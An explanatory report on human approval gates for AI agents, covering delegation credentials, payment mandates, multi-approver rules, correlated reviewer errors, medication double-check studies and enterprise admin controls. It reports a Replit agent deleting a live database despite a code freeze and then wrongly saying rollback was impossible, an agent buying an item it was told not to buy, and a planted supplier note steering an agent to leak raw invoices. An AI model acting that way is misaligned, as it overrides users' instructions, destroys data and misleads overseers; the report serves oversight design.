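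South and colleagues propose a delegation credential for standing permissions. It identifies the AI agent and its properties, lists what the agent may do and in which contexts, and includes information about the user. Cryptographic signatures let a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. The credential extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, so websites could add it to their existing login systems. South and colleagues also propose translating permissions written in everyday language, such as "pay the household bills," into precise rules that people can audit.

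Those limits work only if the website receives them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid token, which the user may have authorized weeks earlier, and the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

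*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines the standing grant with fresh approvals. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, a key stored on a device and typically unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. The mandate lists the websites the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each later request from the agent indicates whether a person approved that specific action and, if so, includes their signature. The design seems to assume a single approver. In the family's version, the mother would sign the mandate and the daughter would sign the fresh approvals.

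A standing grant also has to end when the mother withdraws it. Under *Mandato*, she signs a revocation, and any checkpoint that hasn't received a recent list of revocations blocks the agent from acting.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two signed mandates for purchases. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular set of items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. The merchant signs the checkout, and both mandates are tied to a digest of it, so they no longer match the checkout if a price or item changes.

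A user who is present sees the final checkout and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that contain limits, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code and forbids using a language model in the screen where the user gives consent. The signed mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, though they don't settle who bears the loss.

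One of AP2's protections relies on the agent to obey it. After presenting an open mandate, an agent must not present another unless it has received a rejection. This rule is meant to stop the agent from buying several things on one permission, but AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule. To enforce it, the merchant or the payment companies would have to track which mandates the agent has already used.

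AP2 has five roles, none of which is a third-party approver. It lets developers define new kinds of limits, so an open mandate could perhaps require the daughter's signature above $500, if merchants and payment companies agreed to check for it. That still wouldn't cover the roof payment, because AP2's roadmap lists real-time bank transfers as future work.

### Two of three contacts

The mother could name her daughter, her son and an old friend, and require any two of them to approve, which engineers call an m-of-n rule. The simplest way to enforce it is to send all three the same prepared action and count valid signatures. Schrock also bars whoever proposed the action from approving it, and gives every attempt its own random identifier so that a thief can't combine the son's signature on one attempt with the friend's on another.

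mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's open-source software for controlling agents, shows a sample rule of this kind for companies: an agent that wants to delete records needs two approvals within 30 minutes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why requiring approval from two of three contacts is a popular choice. Suppose the contacts decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of answering an honest request in time, in which case they approve it, and a 10% chance of approving a fraudulent one.

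| Rule | Honest transfer goes through | Fraudulent transfer goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One named contact | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Both of two contacts | 64.0% | 1.0% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from two of three contacts improves both figures compared with a single contact, while each of the other two rules improves one figure and worsens the other.

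The fraud figures depend heavily on the contacts judging independently. If all three see the same forged invoice and either all believe it or all doubt it, the fraudulent transfer goes through 10% of the time under every rule in the table. The family must also decide what effect a refusal has. Under a plain two-of-three rule, the son and the friend can approve the transfer even after the daughter has called the roofer and learned that he never sent an invoice. It would be better for any refusal to pause the payment so the others can read the reason for it.

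### When nobody answers

A request needs a time limit, or the agent may wait forever. AWS lists approval procedures without a time limit as a common mistake. The 120 seconds in the CIBA example would be too short for a daughter who is teaching a class and may need several hours to decide. Her approval can expire much sooner, since the agent is always running and can use it at once. In UT Austin's slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes, which leaves little time for the facts to change between the decision and the payment.

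If the daughter doesn't answer, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. A family could have the request go to the son after four hours. The server should control this order, because an agent or a thief who could choose the approver would choose the more careless one. Silence and refusal need different treatment, and CIBA already returns a different code for each. `expired_token` could send the request to the son, but `access_denied` should end it so that he can't approve a payment the daughter has refused.

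If the son doesn't answer either, the system should default to whichever choice has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if the agent carries out a harmful one, and *D* the damage from blocking a good one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Suppose *p* is 5% and a late payment would mean the mother has to spend $100 on a tarpaulin. Allowing the roof transfer then has an expected cost of $450 and blocking it $95, so the system should block it. For a $40 refill of her heart medicine, allowing the order has an expected cost of $2. Blocking it could leave her without pills over a weekend. If that harm is equivalent to even $1,000, blocking has an expected cost of $950, so the system should allow the order.

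The calculation understates the expected harm of automatic release in two ways. A thief who knows that unanswered requests are approved will send them at 3 a.m., so *p* is higher among unanswered requests. And if the agent orders the wrong drug or dose, the harm can exceed the price of the medicine. The exception should therefore cover only a repeat of an existing prescription, at the same dose and from the usual pharmacy.

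UT Austin's slides forbid treating an approver's unavailability as permission. The medicine rule can respect this if the mother and daughter agree on it in advance, because the permission then comes from their agreement and not from the daughter's silence. Alternatively, when the time runs out, the decision could return to the mother, who would approve the refill herself. For unforeseen emergencies, the slides suggest a "break-glass" path, in which someone can bypass the normal approval after a stronger identity check and another person reviews the action afterwards.

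## When a second approver catches what the first one missed

Dual authorization requires two people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks use it for large payments. One employee, the maker, enters the amount and the account number, and a colleague, the checker, reviews the entry and releases the money. The software blocks the maker from releasing her own entry. Many companies set up their business accounts the same way, often only for payments above a certain amount.

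The rule is meant to catch mistakes and make fraud harder. The checker may notice an extra zero that the maker overlooked, and a maker who wants to pay herself needs the checker to collude with her. The protection against fraud also depends on careful checking, because a dishonest maker doesn't need an accomplice if the checker releases everything unread.

With AI agents, it is less obvious who the two people are. Suppose a clerk's agent enters a payment and the clerk releases it. The bank may record two logins, but the clerk controls both. She can still catch the agent's mistakes, but she can also steal without anyone's help. To protect against fraud, someone who doesn't instruct the agent must release the payment. In the roof example, the mother is the first approver of her agent's transfer, and a daughter with a veto is the second.

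### How often both approvers miss

Suppose that the mother would approve 20% of the harmful payments that reached her, and so would her daughter. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 4% would get past both, but this is correct only if their mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same payments, the figure is higher. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *r* the correlation between the misses. The probability that both approvers miss a harmful action is

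*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* · √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each approver is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the scores is the joint miss rate minus *m*₁*m*₂. It also equals *r* times the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) and √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With both miss rates at 20%, the results are:

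| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the mother's misses that the daughter catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The daughter catches 80% of all harmful payments in every row, but at *r* = 1 she catches only those that her mother would have stopped anyway.

Two people can't both miss more often than the better one does alone, so the correlation can be 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If the daughter misses only 5%, the joint rate can't exceed 5%. The correlation can also be negative, because a mother who knows what roofs cost and a daughter who knows how scams work might rarely overlook the same payment.

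If a caller has completely deceived the mother, her miss rate is 100%. The second term of the formula is then zero, and the joint miss rate equals the daughter's. That rate may also be high if the caller has given the mother a story that will convince her daughter.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have asked pairs of nurses to check medicines, so they offer a large real-world test of whether a second person catches more errors. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most medicines, in which the second nurse had to verify the drug, the dose and the calculation without the first nurse saying what the answer should be. If the first nurse does say, the check is "primed". A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked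 then compared the observations with the patients' charts.

Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, 36 got an independent one, 3,296 got a primed one, and 231 got an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever did them.

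The results were better where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose it for 416 of 1,577 such doses, and these had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses without a second check. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower (interval 5% to 46%). Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for a second check more often, which suggests that people ask when they are unsure and that a check is more useful then. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who were multitasking asked less often. The analysis adjusted for multitasking, but there may be other, unmeasured differences.

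*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 earlier studies and rates three as good quality. One of the three observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were 56% lower with double-checking. Another found that double-checking made no significant difference to whether nurses caught a wrong dose, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

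The study of wrong doses was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, and it is the closest of these to a test of an approval gate because the researchers planted the errors. They randomly assigned each pair to give either insulin, which required a double-check, or midazolam, a sedative that didn't. Only 33% of the double-check pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the other pairs. For a planted wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The differences are large, but the sample was small, and the effect of the rule can't be separated from the effect of the drug, since nurses may be more careful with insulin.

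Two larger randomized trials are hard to interpret. The first covered 129,234 doses on wards for older patients in Australia and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. However, it relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. The second covered 5,238 insulin injections and found 28% lower odds of an error with double-checking, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse. It also used anonymous self-reports to count errors in the double-check group and medical records in the other group, which probably made double-checking look better than it was.

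In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that there were few good studies but defended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The Sydney researchers disagreed and called for a large randomized trial. The two positions are closer than they sound, because ISMP was defending independent checks, which the nurses in Sydney carried out for 1% of the doses that required them.

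Double-checks can fail even when the second person reviews the right detail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, although the nurses had discussed the incorrect step in 14 cases. A record of the check would not reveal the failure. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one. Similarly, two valid signatures on an agent's payment prove only that two people approved it.

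The notification "roof repair, $9,000" primes the daughter much as one nurse primes another, because she learns what she is supposed to find before she checks. For a more independent check, she could look up the roofer's account number on an old bill and type it in before the app shows her the number in the agent's request. Software could then compare the two. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for rare, large payments, and it would not work for a roofer the family has never paid.

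### Less effort when someone else is checking

Adding a second approver can also change the miss rates in the formula, because a person may check less carefully when someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect someone who receives very few requests.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 decisions, and participants could check each one by opening two readings while also handling two other tasks. Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed they shared the checking with the person next to them and that only the team's result would count.

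People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each checked 85 decisions independently would be expected to cover about 119, so the partners gained little because each checked less, not because their checks overlapped unusually much. The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results measure effort rather than how many errors people caught.

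Two experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included automation failures for participants to catch. People in two-person teams who didn't expect feedback on their own work found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team as a whole did no better than one person. When team members expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

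If the loss is large enough, it can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose a mother and her daughter would each catch 80% of harmful payments when deciding alone, and sharing the job reduces this by a quarter, to 60%. If their misses are independent, they both miss 16% of harmful payments, compared with 20% for the mother alone. If their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5, they both miss 28%, so adding the daughter has made the mother's money less safe.

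Adding too many approvers can make review less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument Cymek and colleagues summarize, calculated that if each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable.

In the plant experiments, partners worked at the same time, but a daughter would usually get the request after her mother had approved it. Cymek (2024) studied checks done one after the other in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images alone for rare targets, a task modeled on breast-cancer screening, and 40 others worked in sequential pairs. When the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, there was no sign of loafing, and pairs found more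 targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching, though they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. These pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

A second review can therefore still be useful when the reviewer has seen the first decision, but the reviewer may put less effort into it. It would be easy to build an agent's gate that hides the mother's approval until the daughter has answered. But if requests reach the daughter only after her mother has approved them, she could guess that her mother had said yes. Sending each request to both at once would avoid this, although the daughter would also receive requests that her mother was going to refuse.

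Individual feedback is harder to provide, because harmful requests are rare and approvers may not learn which ones they missed. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. A company could send approvers fake payment requests that cannot move money, then tell each approver which ones she missed. A family could do the same, but relatives may be less willing than employees to be tested.

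A person may also loaf when an AI system has reviewed an action first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people look for defects on circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had already inspected. The second group seems to have searched the boards as thoroughly as the first but paid less attention to what they saw. If this also happens with approvals, telling a daughter that an automated reviewer has already cleared a payment could make her less careful, and measuring how long she looks at the screen might not reveal the problem.

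### When the same fault misleads everyone

Two careful, independent-minded approvers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both approvers err. The same problem occurs in machines with backup parts. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems that the pilots used to steer. The plane had three so that it could survive the loss of one or two.

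Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon shows how three human approvers can all make the same mistake. In August 2020 the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent $894 million, repaying a loan that was not due until 2023, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022). The trial judge later explained that the bank's software could process the interest payment only as part of a repayment of the whole loan, so the staff had to direct the principal to an internal account by changing three fields on the screen. They changed only one. The person who entered the payment, the person who checked it and the manager who gave final approval all believed that was enough.

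A fourth approver with the same belief would have approved it too. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much, and everyone expected the interest to leave. A screen that showed $894 million going out would probably have stopped any of the three approvers, even if they had misunderstood the fields. When an agent prepares a payment, it would therefore help to show approvers the expected result, such as the balance after the transfer, along with the instructions the agent filled in.

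Some lenders returned the money Citibank had sent by mistake, but others kept about $500 million. Citibank lost in the trial court in 2021 and won on appeal in September 2022. It settled with the last 10 lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

In February 2025, thieves deliberately created a common cause of failure at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and stole about $1.5 billion from a wallet that needed approvals from several people. They tampered with the software that displayed transactions, so the approvers saw what looked like a routine transfer. The approvers' signatures were genuine, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Because all the approvers relied on the same compromised software to see what they were signing, the thieves didn't have to deceive each of them separately.

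Bybit also shows that *r* can change with the situation, even for the same two people. A mother and daughter might make nearly independent mistakes about ordinary bills, but a thief who knows that both must approve has a reason to deceive them both through something they share, such as the agent's summary, a forged invoice or the app where they read the request. A correlation measured on honest mistakes would then be much too low for fraud.

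The daughter could check the roof payment independently by calling the roofer at the number on an old bill instead of the one on the new invoice. The family could also have the mother review the payment in the agent's app and the daughter review it in the bank's. An automated second approver lacks this independence if it reads only the agent's account of the payment, and perhaps also if it runs on the same AI model as the agent.

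### Whether a second review is worth its cost

A second approver costs time and sometimes blocks a good payment. When the second person sees every request, the review is worth having if

*b* · (*m*₁ − joint miss rate) · *L* > *c* + (1 − *b*) · *f* · *F*

Here *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *L* is the loss from a harmful action, *c* is the cost of one review, *f* is the share of harmless requests that the second person blocks, and *F* is the cost of each false block. The left side is the average loss the second person prevents per request, and the right side is the cost she adds per request.

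Take a loss of $5,000, a review that costs $1, and a 2% chance of a false block that costs $20. The reviews and false blocks together cost about $1.40 per request. With both miss rates at 20%, the loss that the second person prevents per request is:

| Correlation *r* | If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 request in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| 0.5 | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

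The second review is worth its $1.40 cost if more than about 1 request in 570 is harmful and the approvers' mistakes are independent (*r* = 0). At *r* = 0.5, the break-even point is about 1 in 290. The review is therefore worth the cost at either value of *r* if 1 request in 100 is harmful, but not if only 1 in 1,000 is.

One dollar is cheap for a human review. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which cost about 5.90 Australian dollars at the hospital's hourly rate, not counting the time spent finding her. If each review in the example cost $4, the total would be about $4.40 per request. At *r* = 0.5, the second review would cost more than it saved, even if 1 request in 100 were harmful.

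The simplest way to improve the result is to send the second person fewer, riskier requests. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a rule such as "new payee, over $500" selects 5% of all requests but half of the harmful ones. Among the selected requests, 1 in 100 is harmful, so a second review is worthwhile for them even though it wasn't for every request. But the second person never sees the other half of the harmful requests.

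The $9,000 roof transfer passes the test fairly easily. As before, the chance of fraud is 5%, and a late honest payment means spending $100 on a tarpaulin. If the daughter's time is worth $10 and she would block 10% of honest requests, the review costs $19.50 on average. With *r* = 0.5 and both miss rates again at 20%, it prevents an average loss of $36. If the forged invoice is good enough to push *r* above about 0.73, the review costs more than it saves, unless the daughter calls the roofer.

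The test treats one loss of $9,000 as equal to 900 losses of $10, although the single large loss could wipe out a family's savings. For losses of that size, a second approver may be worth having even when the test indicates otherwise. Families will also rarely know *b*, *r* or either miss rate, which the test requires. A company could estimate *r* and the miss rates by inserting fake requests, if it records each approver's decision separately.

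### The two-person check in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organization using a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). These systems recognize people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing data about their faces or bodies with a database. For example, a system might search a database of photographs for a face from a security camera.

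The rule doesn't apply to most of what an AI agent does. It doesn't cover payments, nor does it cover a Face ID check that confirms who is approving one, because biometric verification is not remote identification. The European Commission also excludes a face recognition system that checks for banned visitors at a stadium entrance, because people actively step in front of it. The rule would apply to an agent only if it were part of a system that identified people remotely, such as one that searched camera footage for a suspected shoplifter and then proposed to bar her from a store.

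The two-person check also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exempt some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

The word "separately" suggests that each person must examine the match themselves, which would rule out much of what the Sydney nurses did. But Article 14(5) doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first decided. Recital 73 of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. They may therefore look at the same blurred image beside the same suggested match, and the image could mislead them both. Another part of Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay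 aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which may help but doesn't make the image any clearer.

The rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027. Systems on the market or in use before then come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

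## Administrators as gatekeepers in organizations

An employer can approve or block an employee's payments without being asked to, unlike a daughter, who can approve her mother's payments only because her mother asked her to. If a clerk at Hill Roofing uses an agent to pay suppliers, the money and the bank login belong to the company, and the company bears the loss if the agent pays a thief. The clerk is spending the company's money under the company's rules, so a manager who stops the payment isn't overruling her in her own affairs.

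The company can also make approval part of somebody's job. It can train a finance manager to do it, give her time for it and appoint a deputy for her holidays, whereas the daughter does it as a favor between classes. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, suggests in its training material for administrators that whoever is responsible for data risk should sign off before Claude is allowed to change records in a company's systems.

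This authority covers only the company's accounts. If the clerk's agent also handles her private banking, her employer has no more right to approve payments from her private accounts than a stranger has.

### Approving a tool, a policy or an action

An administrator can approve a tool once, set a standing policy for what it may do, or approve a single action.

| What the administrator approves | When | What she can judge | What can still go wrong |
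|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Once, before people use it | Who made it and what access it wants | Any harmful use of that access |
| A policy | In advance, for a whole class of actions | Whether the class is usually safe | A harmful action in a permitted class |
| An action | Each time | The details on her screen | Whatever those details leave out |

Companies that use Microsoft Entra, a system for managing accounts and logins, can approve tools through its admin consent workflow. Employees who can't give an app access to company data themselves can send a request to designated reviewers. According to Microsoft's *Review admin consent requests*, a reviewer sees the permissions the app wants, who asked for it and why. If the reviewer approves, everyone in the organization can use the app, not only the employee who asked, unless an administrator has restricted it to certain people. Employees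 can request the app again after a denial, but not after a block.

According to Microsoft's *Configure the admin consent workflow*, someone named as a reviewer can approve an app only if she also has a role that can grant the permissions it requests. Only a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, can approve an app that requests Microsoft Graph application permissions, which let software work without a signed-in user.

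ChatGPT's business plans rely more on policies set in advance. Administrators choose which apps members can connect and, for many apps, which read and write actions ChatGPT can take, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. They also decide whether new actions that an app's developer adds are on or off by default. Another setting determines when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. One option lets it take low-risk actions without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail.

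The confirmation setting covers ordinary conversations but not workspace agents, which employees build for repeated tasks and share with colleagues. These agents ask before they change anything in an app, but for some apps the builder can switch this to "Never ask," according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. An administrator can still impose limits that the builder can't remove. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes turning off actions for the whole workspace and restricting the values an action accepts.

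In Claude's Enterprise plan, administrators set each tool in a connected app to "Always allow," "Needs approval" or "Blocked." When a tool is set to "Needs approval," the employee rather than an administrator approves each use. Employees can choose a stricter setting than the organization's, but not a looser one.

Both companies' controls let the administrator decide whether Claude or ChatGPT must ask for approval, but the employee answers the request. Neither set of controls appears to let Hill Roofing's finance manager have each large supplier payment sent to her for approval.

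Software teams have had that kind of gate for years. Many use GitHub, a service that stores code and can also deploy it, or put a new version into live use. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a rule that makes a deployment wait for approval from a required reviewer. A team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, and only one needs to approve. Until then, the waiting job can't read the passwords and keys stored for the live system. An AI agent that started the deployment would therefore lack the passwords and keys to finish it, even if it ignored its instructions.

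### Approval by people far from the work

Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team to approve important software changes. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software, compared organizations with and without this kind of approval in its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents whose organizations had it were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA also checked whether such approval was linked to a smaller share of failed changes and found no evidence that it was.

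DORA's explanation is that more approvals slow a team down, so it releases changes in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. The survey data fitted this explanation. DORA recommends that a teammate review each change while the work is under way, with automated tests to catch common faults. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* presents peer review as a finding of the 2019 research, but the 2019 chapter presents it as a recommendation. In that chapter, teams that clearly understood their approval process had 1.8 times higher odds of being in the top group, regardless of who approved their changes.

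DORA's claim that approval boards have a "negative impact" is stronger than a survey can support. The figure of more than 31,000 professionals in the abstract of *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) is a total over six years, and the method groups respondents by their answers. Nobody assigned boards to companies at random. A bank with fragile old software, for example, might release slowly and also keep a board because every release is dangerous. DORA also notes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so failures could lead to boards as well as result from them. Speed is also part of how DORA measures performance, so a board that takes a week lowers a team's score even if it does its job well.

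Later research hasn't settled the matter. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also associated effective change management with more automation and less manual approval, but it has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. More recently, Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI helps teams release more software but often reduces stability, so reviewers may face more changes of lower quality.

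The main point that carries over from DORA to agents is that people far from a change may not understand its implications. An IT administrator is usually far from what an employee's agent is doing. Suppose an employee tells her agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and the company allows the tool. An administrator who didn't know about the restriction would have no reason to open the file, though a colleague who did might.

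Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used this example and others like it to test what reviewers need to see. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
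|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Like a distant administrator, the volunteers didn't know the work, and context helped them a good deal. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. It reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A real administrator might see one unsafe request in a thousand and expect the next request to be safe. The study didn't include colleagues who already knew the task,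 so it can't show how much better they would do.

An administrator can enforce a rule that requires no knowledge of the work, such as a ban on deleting live records, much better than she can judge whether a particular file breaks a promise to a client. Someone else should probably make that judgment.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a Replit agent building software for the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin erased a live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The deletion wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), whose account draws largely on Lemkin's posts. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, and he recovered the records himself.

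When Lemkin questioned the agent, it gave panic as the explanation. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and the explanation matters less than the agent's ability to delete the records. The agent seems to have received the freeze only as an instruction.

A standing policy would have prevented this if software had enforced it by giving the agent a practice database and no access to the live one. Approving the tool would not have helped, since Lemkin had chosen Replit himself. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a separation of the practice and live databases "to prevent this categorically," according to Tom's Hardware. This separation also protects someone who has no colleague to ask.

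Some companies will want an agent to repair live records, so they can't cut off its access completely. They could instead withhold the live database's password until a second person approves the specific action, as GitHub does for deployments. This could have stopped the deletion. The approver would have needed to know only that a freeze was on and that the command deleted live data. If she had asked the agent whether the deletion was reversible, she might have received another wrong answer, so approvers should get that information from the backup system.

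### How many requests one administrator can review

If 200 employees each had an agent that sent the administrator five requests a day, she would receive 1,000 requests. At 38.6 seconds each, the median time for the full log in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would take her almost 11 hours, so she would have to skim or fall behind.

The largest measurement of people skimming approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each tester's session with the company's coding agent, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

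Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss because it compares testers under the same conditions. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. A person may reject a plan only to improve it, but people could still pay more attention when asked about one whole plan than when asked about each of its forty steps.

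People also turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

A standing policy reduces the number of requests, but someone has to write it well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), policies that participants wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less agent overreach than asking them about each action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). The policy group had only 16 people. An administrator with training and time might write better rules, but the experiment didn't test this. All these figures describe people supervising agents for themselves or for a study.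 Comparable measurements of administrators approving the actions of other people's agents don't seem to exist yet.

The common answer to the workload is tiered review. AWS, for example, recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes also sending unfamiliar actions to a person. Microsoft has told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic also still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 2% of the 1,000 requests reach the administrator, she can review them in about 13 minutes.

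Tiers fail if too many requests end up in the top one, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A human colleague might resent waiting for a busy finance manager, but making an agent wait does little harm unless the task is urgent.

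The company also needs to check whether its reviewers read the requests they approve. Besides planted requests, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is more independent in practice than it is under the company's policy.

### Who may approve, and who may go around the gate

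The reviewer must also be someone other than the requester. GitHub originally let a required reviewer approve a deployment that she had started. In October 2023, it added an option to prevent this (*Actions*, 2023), which gives companies that turn it on a form of dual authorization.

An employee could still get around the rule by having her agent start the deployment from its own account and then approving it herself, just as a clerk could release a payment that her agent had entered. The company therefore needs to record who instructed the agent and count the employee and her agent as one requester.

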